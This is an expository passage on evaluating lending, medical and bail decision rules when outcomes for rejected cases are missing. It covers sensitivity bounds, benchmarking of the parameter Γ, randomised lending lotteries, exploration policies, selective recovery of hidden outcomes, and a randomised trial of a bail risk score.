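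The method of Guerdan and colleagues works with any assumption that sets lower and upper bounds on the risk of rejected cases, whether it comes from a sensitivity model or from differences between decision-makers. The method narrows the range for the difference between two policies in accuracy, true positive rate and false positive rate, but not in the share of selected cases that turn out positive, because that measure already excludes people whom neither policy selects.

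Guerdan and colleagues tried it on about 48,000 records of patients whom doctors had considered for a care programme for people at high risk. The existing policy combined a risk score with the doctors' judgement, and the alternative used predicted costs alone. The records did not identify the doctors, so the researchers could not compare lenient and strict ones and used Tan's model instead. They compared the policies on negative predictive value, which is the share of the people left out by a policy who do not have the condition it screens for. Bounding the difference directly, they found that the cost-based policy did worse in every group except white patients under 65. When they subtracted separate ranges instead, the result was clear only for patients aged 65 and over. The records were a synthetic copy that preserved the averages and correlations of the real ones, so the researchers do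 not treat the result as a verdict on the actual programme. They also found in simulations that with few cases the narrower range misses the true difference more often, because it leaves less room for estimation error.

### What counts as a plausible Γ

A breakdown value of 3.46 is reassuring only if hidden information is unlikely to make that much difference. To judge this, analysts usually remove a recorded feature, treat it as something the officers saw but did not record, and calculate how large Γ would have to be to account for its absence.

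In the lending example, the lender can hide the score itself. Among all accepted applicants, 7.3% defaulted, compared with 17.5% of all rejected applicants in World A, a ratio of 2.4. The officers' private knowledge would overturn the claim that the new rule catches half of defaulters only if it separated good customers from bad ones better than the score does. That seems unlikely for a score built from a full credit report, and more likely for one built from a short form.

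With Tan's model, the analyst looks at decisions instead, as Jin and colleagues do, and measures how much the estimated odds change when a feature is left out. Hiding the score changes the odds of acceptance by a factor of up to 5.3, more than twice the ratio of default rates. The officers followed the score closely, but it is only loosely related to default. A benchmark based on decisions can therefore overstate the danger of hidden information, especially when the hidden feature has little to do with the outcome. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) addresses this with separate benchmarks for the outcome, for selection, and for how closely the two effects align. An analyst can then ask, for example, whether a hidden factor could plausibly explain more than 5% of the variation in outcomes that the recorded features don't explain.

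Such comparisons sometimes undermine a conclusion. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) re-examines whether right heart catheterisation, a procedure for monitoring very ill patients, reduces survival at 30 days. Only eight or nine of the 47 recorded features, including income, race and sex, had a benchmark below the breakdown value. Leaving out almost any of the others changed the odds by more than was needed to explain away the apparent harm, so the paper does not conclude that the procedure was harmful.

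*Calibrated sensitivity models* (McClean, Branson and Kennedy, 2024) identifies two faults in how researchers usually benchmark hidden information against recorded features. First, they leave out one feature at a time, which misses the joint effect of similar features. If a lender records both salary and taxable income, removing only one changes almost nothing because the other carries the same information, so income looks unimportant. Removing both gives a fairer benchmark. Second, researchers tend to treat the benchmark as exact, although it is an estimate from the same limited data.

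Ignoring the statistical uncertainty in the estimates can change the conclusion of a sensitivity analysis. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) estimates the effect of a sibling's death on educational attainment at −0.52. The hidden factor here might be that the dead sibling had been disabled. To judge how strong a hidden factor would have to be, the study used the effect of having a mother who gave birth as a teenager, −0.232, as a benchmark. A hidden factor no stronger than that could not account for the result. But the confidence intervals allow the benchmark to be as strong as −0.383 and the effect of the death to be as weak as −0.344, and with those values the test is inconclusive.

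McClean and colleagues propose building the benchmark into the model by limiting hidden confounding to Γ times the measured confounding, rather than to a fixed number. At Γ = 1, hidden information can matter at most as much as the chosen recorded features. With this model, the confidence interval includes the uncertainty about the benchmark. They find that allowing for this uncertainty can make a conclusion look either more or less robust than the usual approach does.

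Some parameters are interpreted this way but don't behave accordingly. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) tests several by hiding some of the 22 features in a dataset and checking whether the parameter falls below 1 when the hidden features matter less than the rest. One parameter was below 1 in 28.7% of cases with 3 features hidden and in 49.5% with 19 hidden, although hiding more features should have made this less common. Another parameter gave the right answer almost every time.

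Past policy changes, where they exist, are a better guide because they show real outcomes for people who would normally have been rejected. Suppose that during a sales drive the lender's officers accepted 2,000 of 4,000 high scorers instead of the usual 1,000, and 460 defaulted. If the usual 1,000 would have produced 200 defaults, the additional 1,000 account for 260, a default rate of 26%, or 1.3 times the usual rate. The lender now has evidence about a third of the applicants it would usually reject, but it still knows nothing about the other 2,000, who may be riskier. The comparison also fails if the economy changed in the meantime.

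Jin and colleagues use a related check on data from an American job-training programme that assigned eligibility at random. The random assignment gives bounds on the programme's effect that do not depend on a sensitivity model. They use the smallest Λ at which the lower bound from Tan's model is no higher than the lower bound from the random assignment.

### The objection that Γ is a guess

No calculation on the lender's file can determine Γ, since every value from 1 upwards fits the same records. Critics can fairly say that the method moves the unsupported assumption into a parameter. Benchmarks do not remove this difficulty. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that they limit the real hidden factor only if it resembles the recorded features, which is itself a strong assumption. Lenders record what is easy to record, and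 what an officer notices in conversation may differ in kind. McClean and colleagues add that an analyst could make a breakdown value look large by choosing weak features as the benchmark.

Analysts who skip the sensitivity analysis are also choosing a value, Γ = 1, usually without defending it. An analyst who reports a breakdown value doesn't have to choose one. As with worst-case bounds, people who disagree about hidden information can accept the same figure. They can then argue about something specific, such as whether rejected applicants could be three times as risky as accepted ones with the same score. I know of no answer to the objection about benchmarks, except that an analyst who picks them before seeing the results has less room to cheat.

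A conclusion with a low breakdown value can still be correct. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compares estimates from ordinary usage records with an experiment on the same software feature. For general device performance, careful estimates matched the experiment, even though a hidden factor explaining about 1.3% of the remaining variation in both adoption and performance could have reduced the estimated effect to zero. For a second, more targeted measure of performance, no method matched the experiment, probably because a hidden factor affected only that outcome. A Γ that is plausible for one outcome may therefore be wrong for another, even in the same records.

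Auditing some rejected cases can replace part of the guess with a measurement. If the lender approved 150 randomly chosen high scorers whom its officers had rejected, and 48 of them defaulted, the default rate would be 32%, or 1.6 times the rate among accepted high scorers. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio would run from about 1.2 to 2.1, well below the breakdown value of 3.46. Mansouri shows that the choice of which outcomes to recover also matters. In loan data where he had hidden known repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes at random removed 16% of the ambiguity about the model's largest errors. When he instead chose the cases whose outcomes could change the result most, the median reduction was 61%.

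## Collecting outcomes for some rejected cases

A lender can learn more by lending to even a small random sample of rejected applicants than from any analysis of its old file, because the sample supplies the outcomes the file lacks. Suppose the lender randomly picks 5% of the 3,600 people its officers rejected, 30 low scorers and 150 high scorers, and gives them loans. In World B, where rejected applicants default at twice the rate of accepted ones with the same score, about 3 of the 30 and 60 of the 150 would default.

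Before the lottery, the default rate among rejected high scorers could have been anything from 0% to 100%. Of the 150 lottery loans, 60 defaulted, so the estimated rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 32% to 48%. Because the lottery chose the winners at random, they should resemble the other 2,850 rejected high scorers in both recorded features and unrecorded ones, including any the officers knew about. Making four times as many lottery loans would halve the remaining uncertainty, which is ordinary sampling error.

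### Combining the sample with the old records

Each lottery loan represents 20 rejected applicants, so it gets a weight of 20. The 6,400 people the officers accepted represent only themselves, so each gets a weight of 1.

| Score | Officers' loans: defaulted, repaid | Lottery loans: defaulted, repaid | Estimated defaults, all applicants | Estimated repaid, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 270, 5,130 | 3, 27 | 330 | 5,670 |
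| High | 200, 800 | 60, 90 | 1,400 | 2,600 |

The new rule's estimated true positive rate is 1,400/1,730, or 80.9%, and its estimated false positive rate is 2,600/8,270, or 31.4%. Both equal the actual rates in World B. A real lottery would rarely produce exactly the expected numbers, and the 95% interval for the true positive rate is about 77% to 85%.

The file has to record which loans came from the lottery. An analyst who pooled all 1,150 high-score loans would find 260 defaults, a rate of 22.6%, but the true rate for high scorers is 35%.

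With many recorded features, the analyst can combine the lottery with a default model. Each rejected applicant's missing outcome is replaced with

m(X) + (A/0.05) × (Y − m(X))

where m(X) is the predicted risk and A is 1 for a lottery loan and 0 otherwise. This has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, but here the lender chose the acceptance probability itself and knows that it is 5%. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the model is badly wrong. Suppose m(X) is 20% for high scorers, the rate among those the officers accepted. The model predicts 600 defaults among the 3,000 rejected and 30 among the 150 lottery winners, of whom 60 actually default. Multiplying the shortfall of 30 by 20 adds 600, which gives the correct total of 1,200.

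Some winners may turn the loan down, perhaps because they have borrowed elsewhere. If 30 of the 150 did so and 48 of the other 120 defaulted, the default rate for the whole sample would lie between 32% and 52%, depending on how many of the 30 would have defaulted, before allowing for sampling error. Making the offer soon after the rejection can narrow this range by giving winners less time to borrow elsewhere.

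### Sampling for a particular decision

If each good loan earns one unit of profit and each default again loses nine, the 150 high-score lottery loans would lose 450 units in total and the 30 low-score ones would break even. The officers' 6,400 loans earned 1,700 units, so the lottery would cost about a quarter of that profit.

The lender may not need to make the expensive loans to rejected high scorers. The new rule is more profitable than the officers' decisions if fewer than 26.7% of the rejected low scorers would default, however many of the rejected high scorers would. With 3 defaults among 30 low scorers, the 95% interval runs from 2.1% to 26.5%, just below that threshold. With 6 defaults among 60, it would run from about 4% to 21%, and those 60 loans would still break even.

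Low scorers should make up a larger share of the sample even when the aim is to estimate the true positive rate. An extra default among rejected low scorers changes that rate about four times as much as one among rejected high scorers. If the lender drew 62 low scorers and 118 high scorers and weighted them accordingly, the interval would narrow from ±4.0 to ±3.6 percentage points, and the expected number of defaults would fall from 63 to 53.

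### Other ways to obtain outcomes

Few lenders will approve people they believe to be bad risks, although Monedo did so with its 1,967 unscored applicants. The alternatives are cheaper, but they provide outcomes for people other than these bad risks, or no outcomes.

| Method | Whose outcomes it reveals | What can still bias the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random acceptance of rejected cases | A cross-section of everyone rejected | Winners who decline the offer |
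| Random acceptance near the cutoff | Rejected cases that narrowly missed acceptance | Extrapolation to clearly riskier cases |
| Record linkage | People whose outcome is in someone else's records | Unmatched people, and outcomes on different terms |
| Follow-up of rejected cases | Those who can be found and agree to take part | Non-response, and the effects of the rejection itself |
| Expert re-review | Nobody's, since it yields opinions | Errors that reviewers share with the original officers |

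Random acceptance near the cutoff suits a lender considering a slightly looser policy. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 rejected high scorers narrowly missed acceptance, and the lender accepts some of these at random and estimates a default rate of 25% for the 1,000. The rate for all 3,000 could still be anywhere from 8% to 75%, because the outcomes of the other 2,000 are unknown. If the lender assumes that those 2,000 would default at least as often as the ones near the cutoff, the lower limit rises to 25%.

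Record linkage works when the outcome exists but is missing from the file. Mansouri gives the example of a hospital that does not know what happened to patients who later went elsewhere for care. Linkage cannot show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, because the loan was never made. Repayment of another lender's loan is only a proxy, with the weaknesses described earlier.

Following up rejected cases can't reveal the missing outcomes in lending and bail, because the rejection prevents the event of interest. In medicine, an untested patient still either has the disease or doesn't, so a hospital can call back a random sample of untested patients for the test. The main risks are that sicker or more anxious patients are more likely to come, and that the illness may have changed in the meantime.

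Expert re-review is most useful as a supplement to the lottery loans. If reviewers reread all 3,600 rejected files and estimate each applicant's risk, the lender can use their estimates as m(X) in the formula above. The lottery loans then correct any average error in those estimates, and good estimates make the result more precise.

### Rules that keep learning

A lender that retrains its model every year could run a lottery permanently instead of once. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, explain why it may need to. Under a fixed cutoff, a model learns only from people whom earlier versions accepted. If the original cutoff was too strict and the model makes no errors on the accepted cases, a learning method that reacts only to errors will leave the model unchanged, and the lender can go on rejecting good customers indefinitely.

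They illustrate the danger with an invented bank that uses American FICO credit scores and expects to profit if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. The bank sets a starting cutoff, collects repayment data and fits a model to choose later loans. Starting cutoffs of 650 or more led to essentially useless decisions, however much data the bank collected, while lower cutoffs could lead to nearly optimal ones.

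Their remedy is an "exploring" policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. It can accept all applicants who seem safe and randomly accept some of the rest. Because the lender knows each applicant's probability of acceptance, it can weight the resulting loans to estimate how any other policy would perform. The lender can limit its losses by giving bad risks a very low probability, but this brings back the problem of extreme weights.

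Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, objects that this approach ignores the cost of exploring. He instead chooses the policy that maximises

expected sum of γⁱ × aᵢ × (yᵢ − c)

where aᵢ is 1 if the lender accepts applicant i, yᵢ is 1 if the applicant repays, and c is the repayment rate at which the lender breaks even. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later profits count for less.

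Suppose a new kind of applicant appears, and the lender thinks default rates of 5% and 20% are equally likely. The average is 12.5%, above the break-even rate of 10%, so a lender that looked only at the next loan would refuse it. But a trial of 100 loans is clearly worthwhile. It would lose 25 units on average, and the lender would almost certainly learn which rate is right. If it is 5%, the next 1,000 loans earn 500 units. If it is 20%, the lender stops lending to these applicants.

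Wei proves that when all applicants look alike, the best policy is to keep lending as long as the observed repayment rate stays above a threshold, and that this threshold rises as outcomes accumulate. In his example, the lender should continue after 1 default in 5 loans but stop after 20 in 100, although the default rate is 20% in both cases. For applicants with different features, he either applies the same policy to each kind separately or uses a model's predicted repayment rate and the confidence of that prediction.

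A learning policy designed for profit can still leave an evaluator without outcomes for rejected cases. Once the lender stops accepting a kind of applicant, it collects no more outcomes for them, even if the economy improves or the early loans were just unlucky. Whether the best policy ever stops accepting them depends on how future rewards are discounted. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) found that when the aim is to maximize the long-run average reward, with no discount, the best policies always keep some chance of acceptance. A lender that expects to evaluate future rules should therefore keep accepting a small random share of applicants, even where its learning policy would reject them all.

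### Which hidden outcomes to buy

Sometimes hidden outcomes exist but cost money to recover, for instance because a clerk has to trace each record. Mansouri works out which outcomes to pay to recover when the aim is to determine a model's largest errors.

He starts with an example in which the records cannot rank two models. Every case has the same recorded features. The outcome is known for a quarter of the cases, and half of those known outcomes are good and half are bad. One model predicts a good outcome for every case, and the other predicts a bad outcome for every case. A wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. Each model's score is its average loss over the worst half of cases.

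The two models do equally well on the known cases. If every hidden outcome is good, the optimistic model is wrong about 12.5% of all cases. These errors make up a quarter of the worst half of cases, so its loss is 0.25. The pessimistic model is wrong about 87.5% of cases, more than enough to fill the worst half, so its loss is 1. If every hidden outcome is bad, the two losses swap. The known outcomes are the same in both scenarios, so they can't show which model has the lower loss, even though overlap holds because every case had a 25% chance of being observed.

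Mansouri's rule is to buy outcomes in order of the ambiguity they remove per unit of cost. For a hidden case, that is proportional to

(range of risks that Γ allows) × (difference in loss between the two outcomes) ÷ (cost of the outcome)

where Γ is the limit on the outcome odds ratio. When the target is the largest errors, only loss above a chosen threshold counts.

Suppose a lender wants to know the mean squared error of its score and sets Γ at 3. Observed high scorers default at 20%, so hidden ones could default at 7.7% to 42.9%, a range of 35 points. If the model predicts 20%, the squared error is 0.04 for a repayer and 0.64 for a defaulter, a difference of 0.6. Multiplying the range by this difference gives 0.21. For low scorers, with a default rate and a prediction of 5%, the product is 0.11. The lender should therefore buy high scorers' outcomes first unless they cost about twice as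 much. If the model had predicted 50% for someone, the squared error would be 0.25 whether they repaid or defaulted, so learning the outcome would not help the lender estimate the mean squared error.

In the experiment with hidden loan repayments mentioned earlier, Mansouri compared this rule with random choice and several other rules. He used 53,367 LendingClub loans and hid about 55% of the outcomes, with defaults more likely to be hidden than repayments. The table shows the results over 20 runs, after he had recovered about 16% of the hidden outcomes.

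| How the recovered outcomes were chosen | Median ambiguity removed |
|---|---|
| Mansouri's rule | 61% |
| At random | 16% |
| Cases least likely to have been observed | 9% |
| Cases with the most uncertain predictions | 0% |

The last row shows a risk of standard active learning, which collects outcomes for the cases with the least certain predictions. Those cases had predictions near 50%, so their outcomes could hardly affect the largest errors.

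The comparison understates the benefit of random sampling because Mansouri's calculation uses each recovered outcome only for its own case and keeps the original limits on all the others. In the lending example without any limits, learning that 60 of the 150 sampled applicants defaulted would narrow the default rate among all 3,000 rejected high scorers only to between 2% and 97%. But because a lottery chose the 150, the lender can generalise from them, which gave the range of 32% to 48%. Mansouri acknowledges that known randomisation can support stronger conclusions. His rule is therefore best used for buying outcomes when the lender has good reason to trust its Γ or can afford to recover a large share of the hidden cases.

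The optimality proof also assumes a fixed model and loss threshold, yes-or-no outcomes, and a limit on the loss. It requires the limits set by Γ to hold separately for the recovered cases and those still hidden, and it does not account for sampling error in the recovered outcomes. The experiment used only loans that had been made, so it does not show how the rule would work for people a lender had turned away.

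### A randomised trial of a bail score

A court can also randomise whether a judge receives advice, rather than randomising the decision itself. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which provides risk scores based on a defendant's age and criminal history, along with a bail recommendation. Staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only when the case number was even. Assignment ran for about 30 months from mid-2017, and a Harvard ethics board approved the experiment.

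The interim data cover only the first hearing for each of 1,891 people. The judge either released each person on a signature, with no payment, or required cash bail. Nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released on a signature alone, so the trial still has missing outcomes.

| | Judge without the scores | Judge with the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released on a signature, then a new crime | 211 | 202 |
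| Released on a signature, no new crime | 494 | 503 |
| Cash bail, outcome after signature release unknown | 238 | 243 |

The judge can make two kinds of error. The first is releasing someone on a signature who then commits a new crime, and the second is demanding cash from someone who would not have committed one if released on a signature. Without the scores, the judge made the first error in 22.4% of cases and the second in somewhere between 0% and 25.2%, so the total error rate lies between 22.4% and 47.6%.

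*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difference between the two columns can nevertheless be measured. The judge received scores in a randomly chosen group of cases, so the share of people who would commit no crime after release on a signature is the same in both groups, apart from sampling error. With the scores, 53.1% of defendants were released on a signature and committed no new crime, compared with 52.4% without them. Unnecessary cash bail must therefore have fallen by the same 0.7 percentage points. Mistaken releases fell by 1.1 points, so total errors fell by 1.7 points after rounding. A simple 95% interval runs from 9 points fewer errors to 5.5 points more.

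Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjust for defendants' features, find no significant improvement in missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Imai and colleagues had also found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The intervals include a moderate benefit or harm, and the data cover only about 40% of the cases enrolled. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report.

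The algorithm never made a decision alone in the trial, so its performance can only be bounded. The outcome is missing where the algorithm recommended a signature and the judge required cash, which happened in 9.4% of the cases without scores. The bounds were narrow enough to show that following every recommendation would have produced more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. Llama 3, a general-purpose language model given the same information, was also harsher than the judge. These results apply to a simple points score and one language model, and are weak evidence about a system trained on local outcomes, like the one in the New York study.

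The method requires the scores to affect defendants only through the bail decision. It would fail if defendants changed their behaviour because the judge told them about their scores. It would also fail if seeing the scores led the judge to order more monitoring, which the analysis leaves out. A judge who learned from the scores in even-numbered cases might decide the odd-numbered ones differently too, which would make the scores look less useful than they are.

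### Harm, consent and cost

The lending lottery would give loans to 117 people who would otherwise have been refused and who would repay. It would also lend to 63 people who would default, leaving them with debts and damaged credit records, although the lender had already judged them bad risks. Rules on responsible lending may forbid some of these loans. The lender could offer smaller loans, but whether someone repays 1,000 euros is only a proxy for whether they would repay 8,000. The lender could also write off the debts of those who default, provided it did not announce this in advance, since announcing it would give borrowers less reason to repay.

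If a court released a random sample of the defendants its judges wanted to detain, much of the harm would fall on the victims of any new crimes, who never agreed to take part. Kilbertus and colleagues call releasing defendants by coin flip unethical, and say that criminal justice needs a wider debate about any use of chance in decisions. The Dane County design avoids most of this problem because a judge still decides every case. In medicine, the harm comes from the test itself, so a hospital can reasonably offer a blood test to a random sample of untested patients, but a biopsy would be hard to justify.

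Asking for consent makes an experiment fairer, but the outcomes of people who decline may remain unknown. If only confident applicants agree to join a lottery, the results describe only confident applicants. Consent is also hard to combine with a design like Dane County's, which depends on defendants not knowing whether the judge has seen their scores.

Mansouri warns that collecting outcomes selectively may burden some groups more than others and may expose sensitive financial or medical information. He recommends checking how the burden falls across groups, obtaining appropriate consent or authorisation, and limiting who can see the data and for how long.

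A lender or court can exclude the most dangerous cases from the lottery and report bounds for them. If a lender left out the 500 riskiest of its 3,000 rejected high scorers, the default rate for the whole group would be uncertain by 17 percentage points, plus sampling error, compared with 100 points before the lottery.
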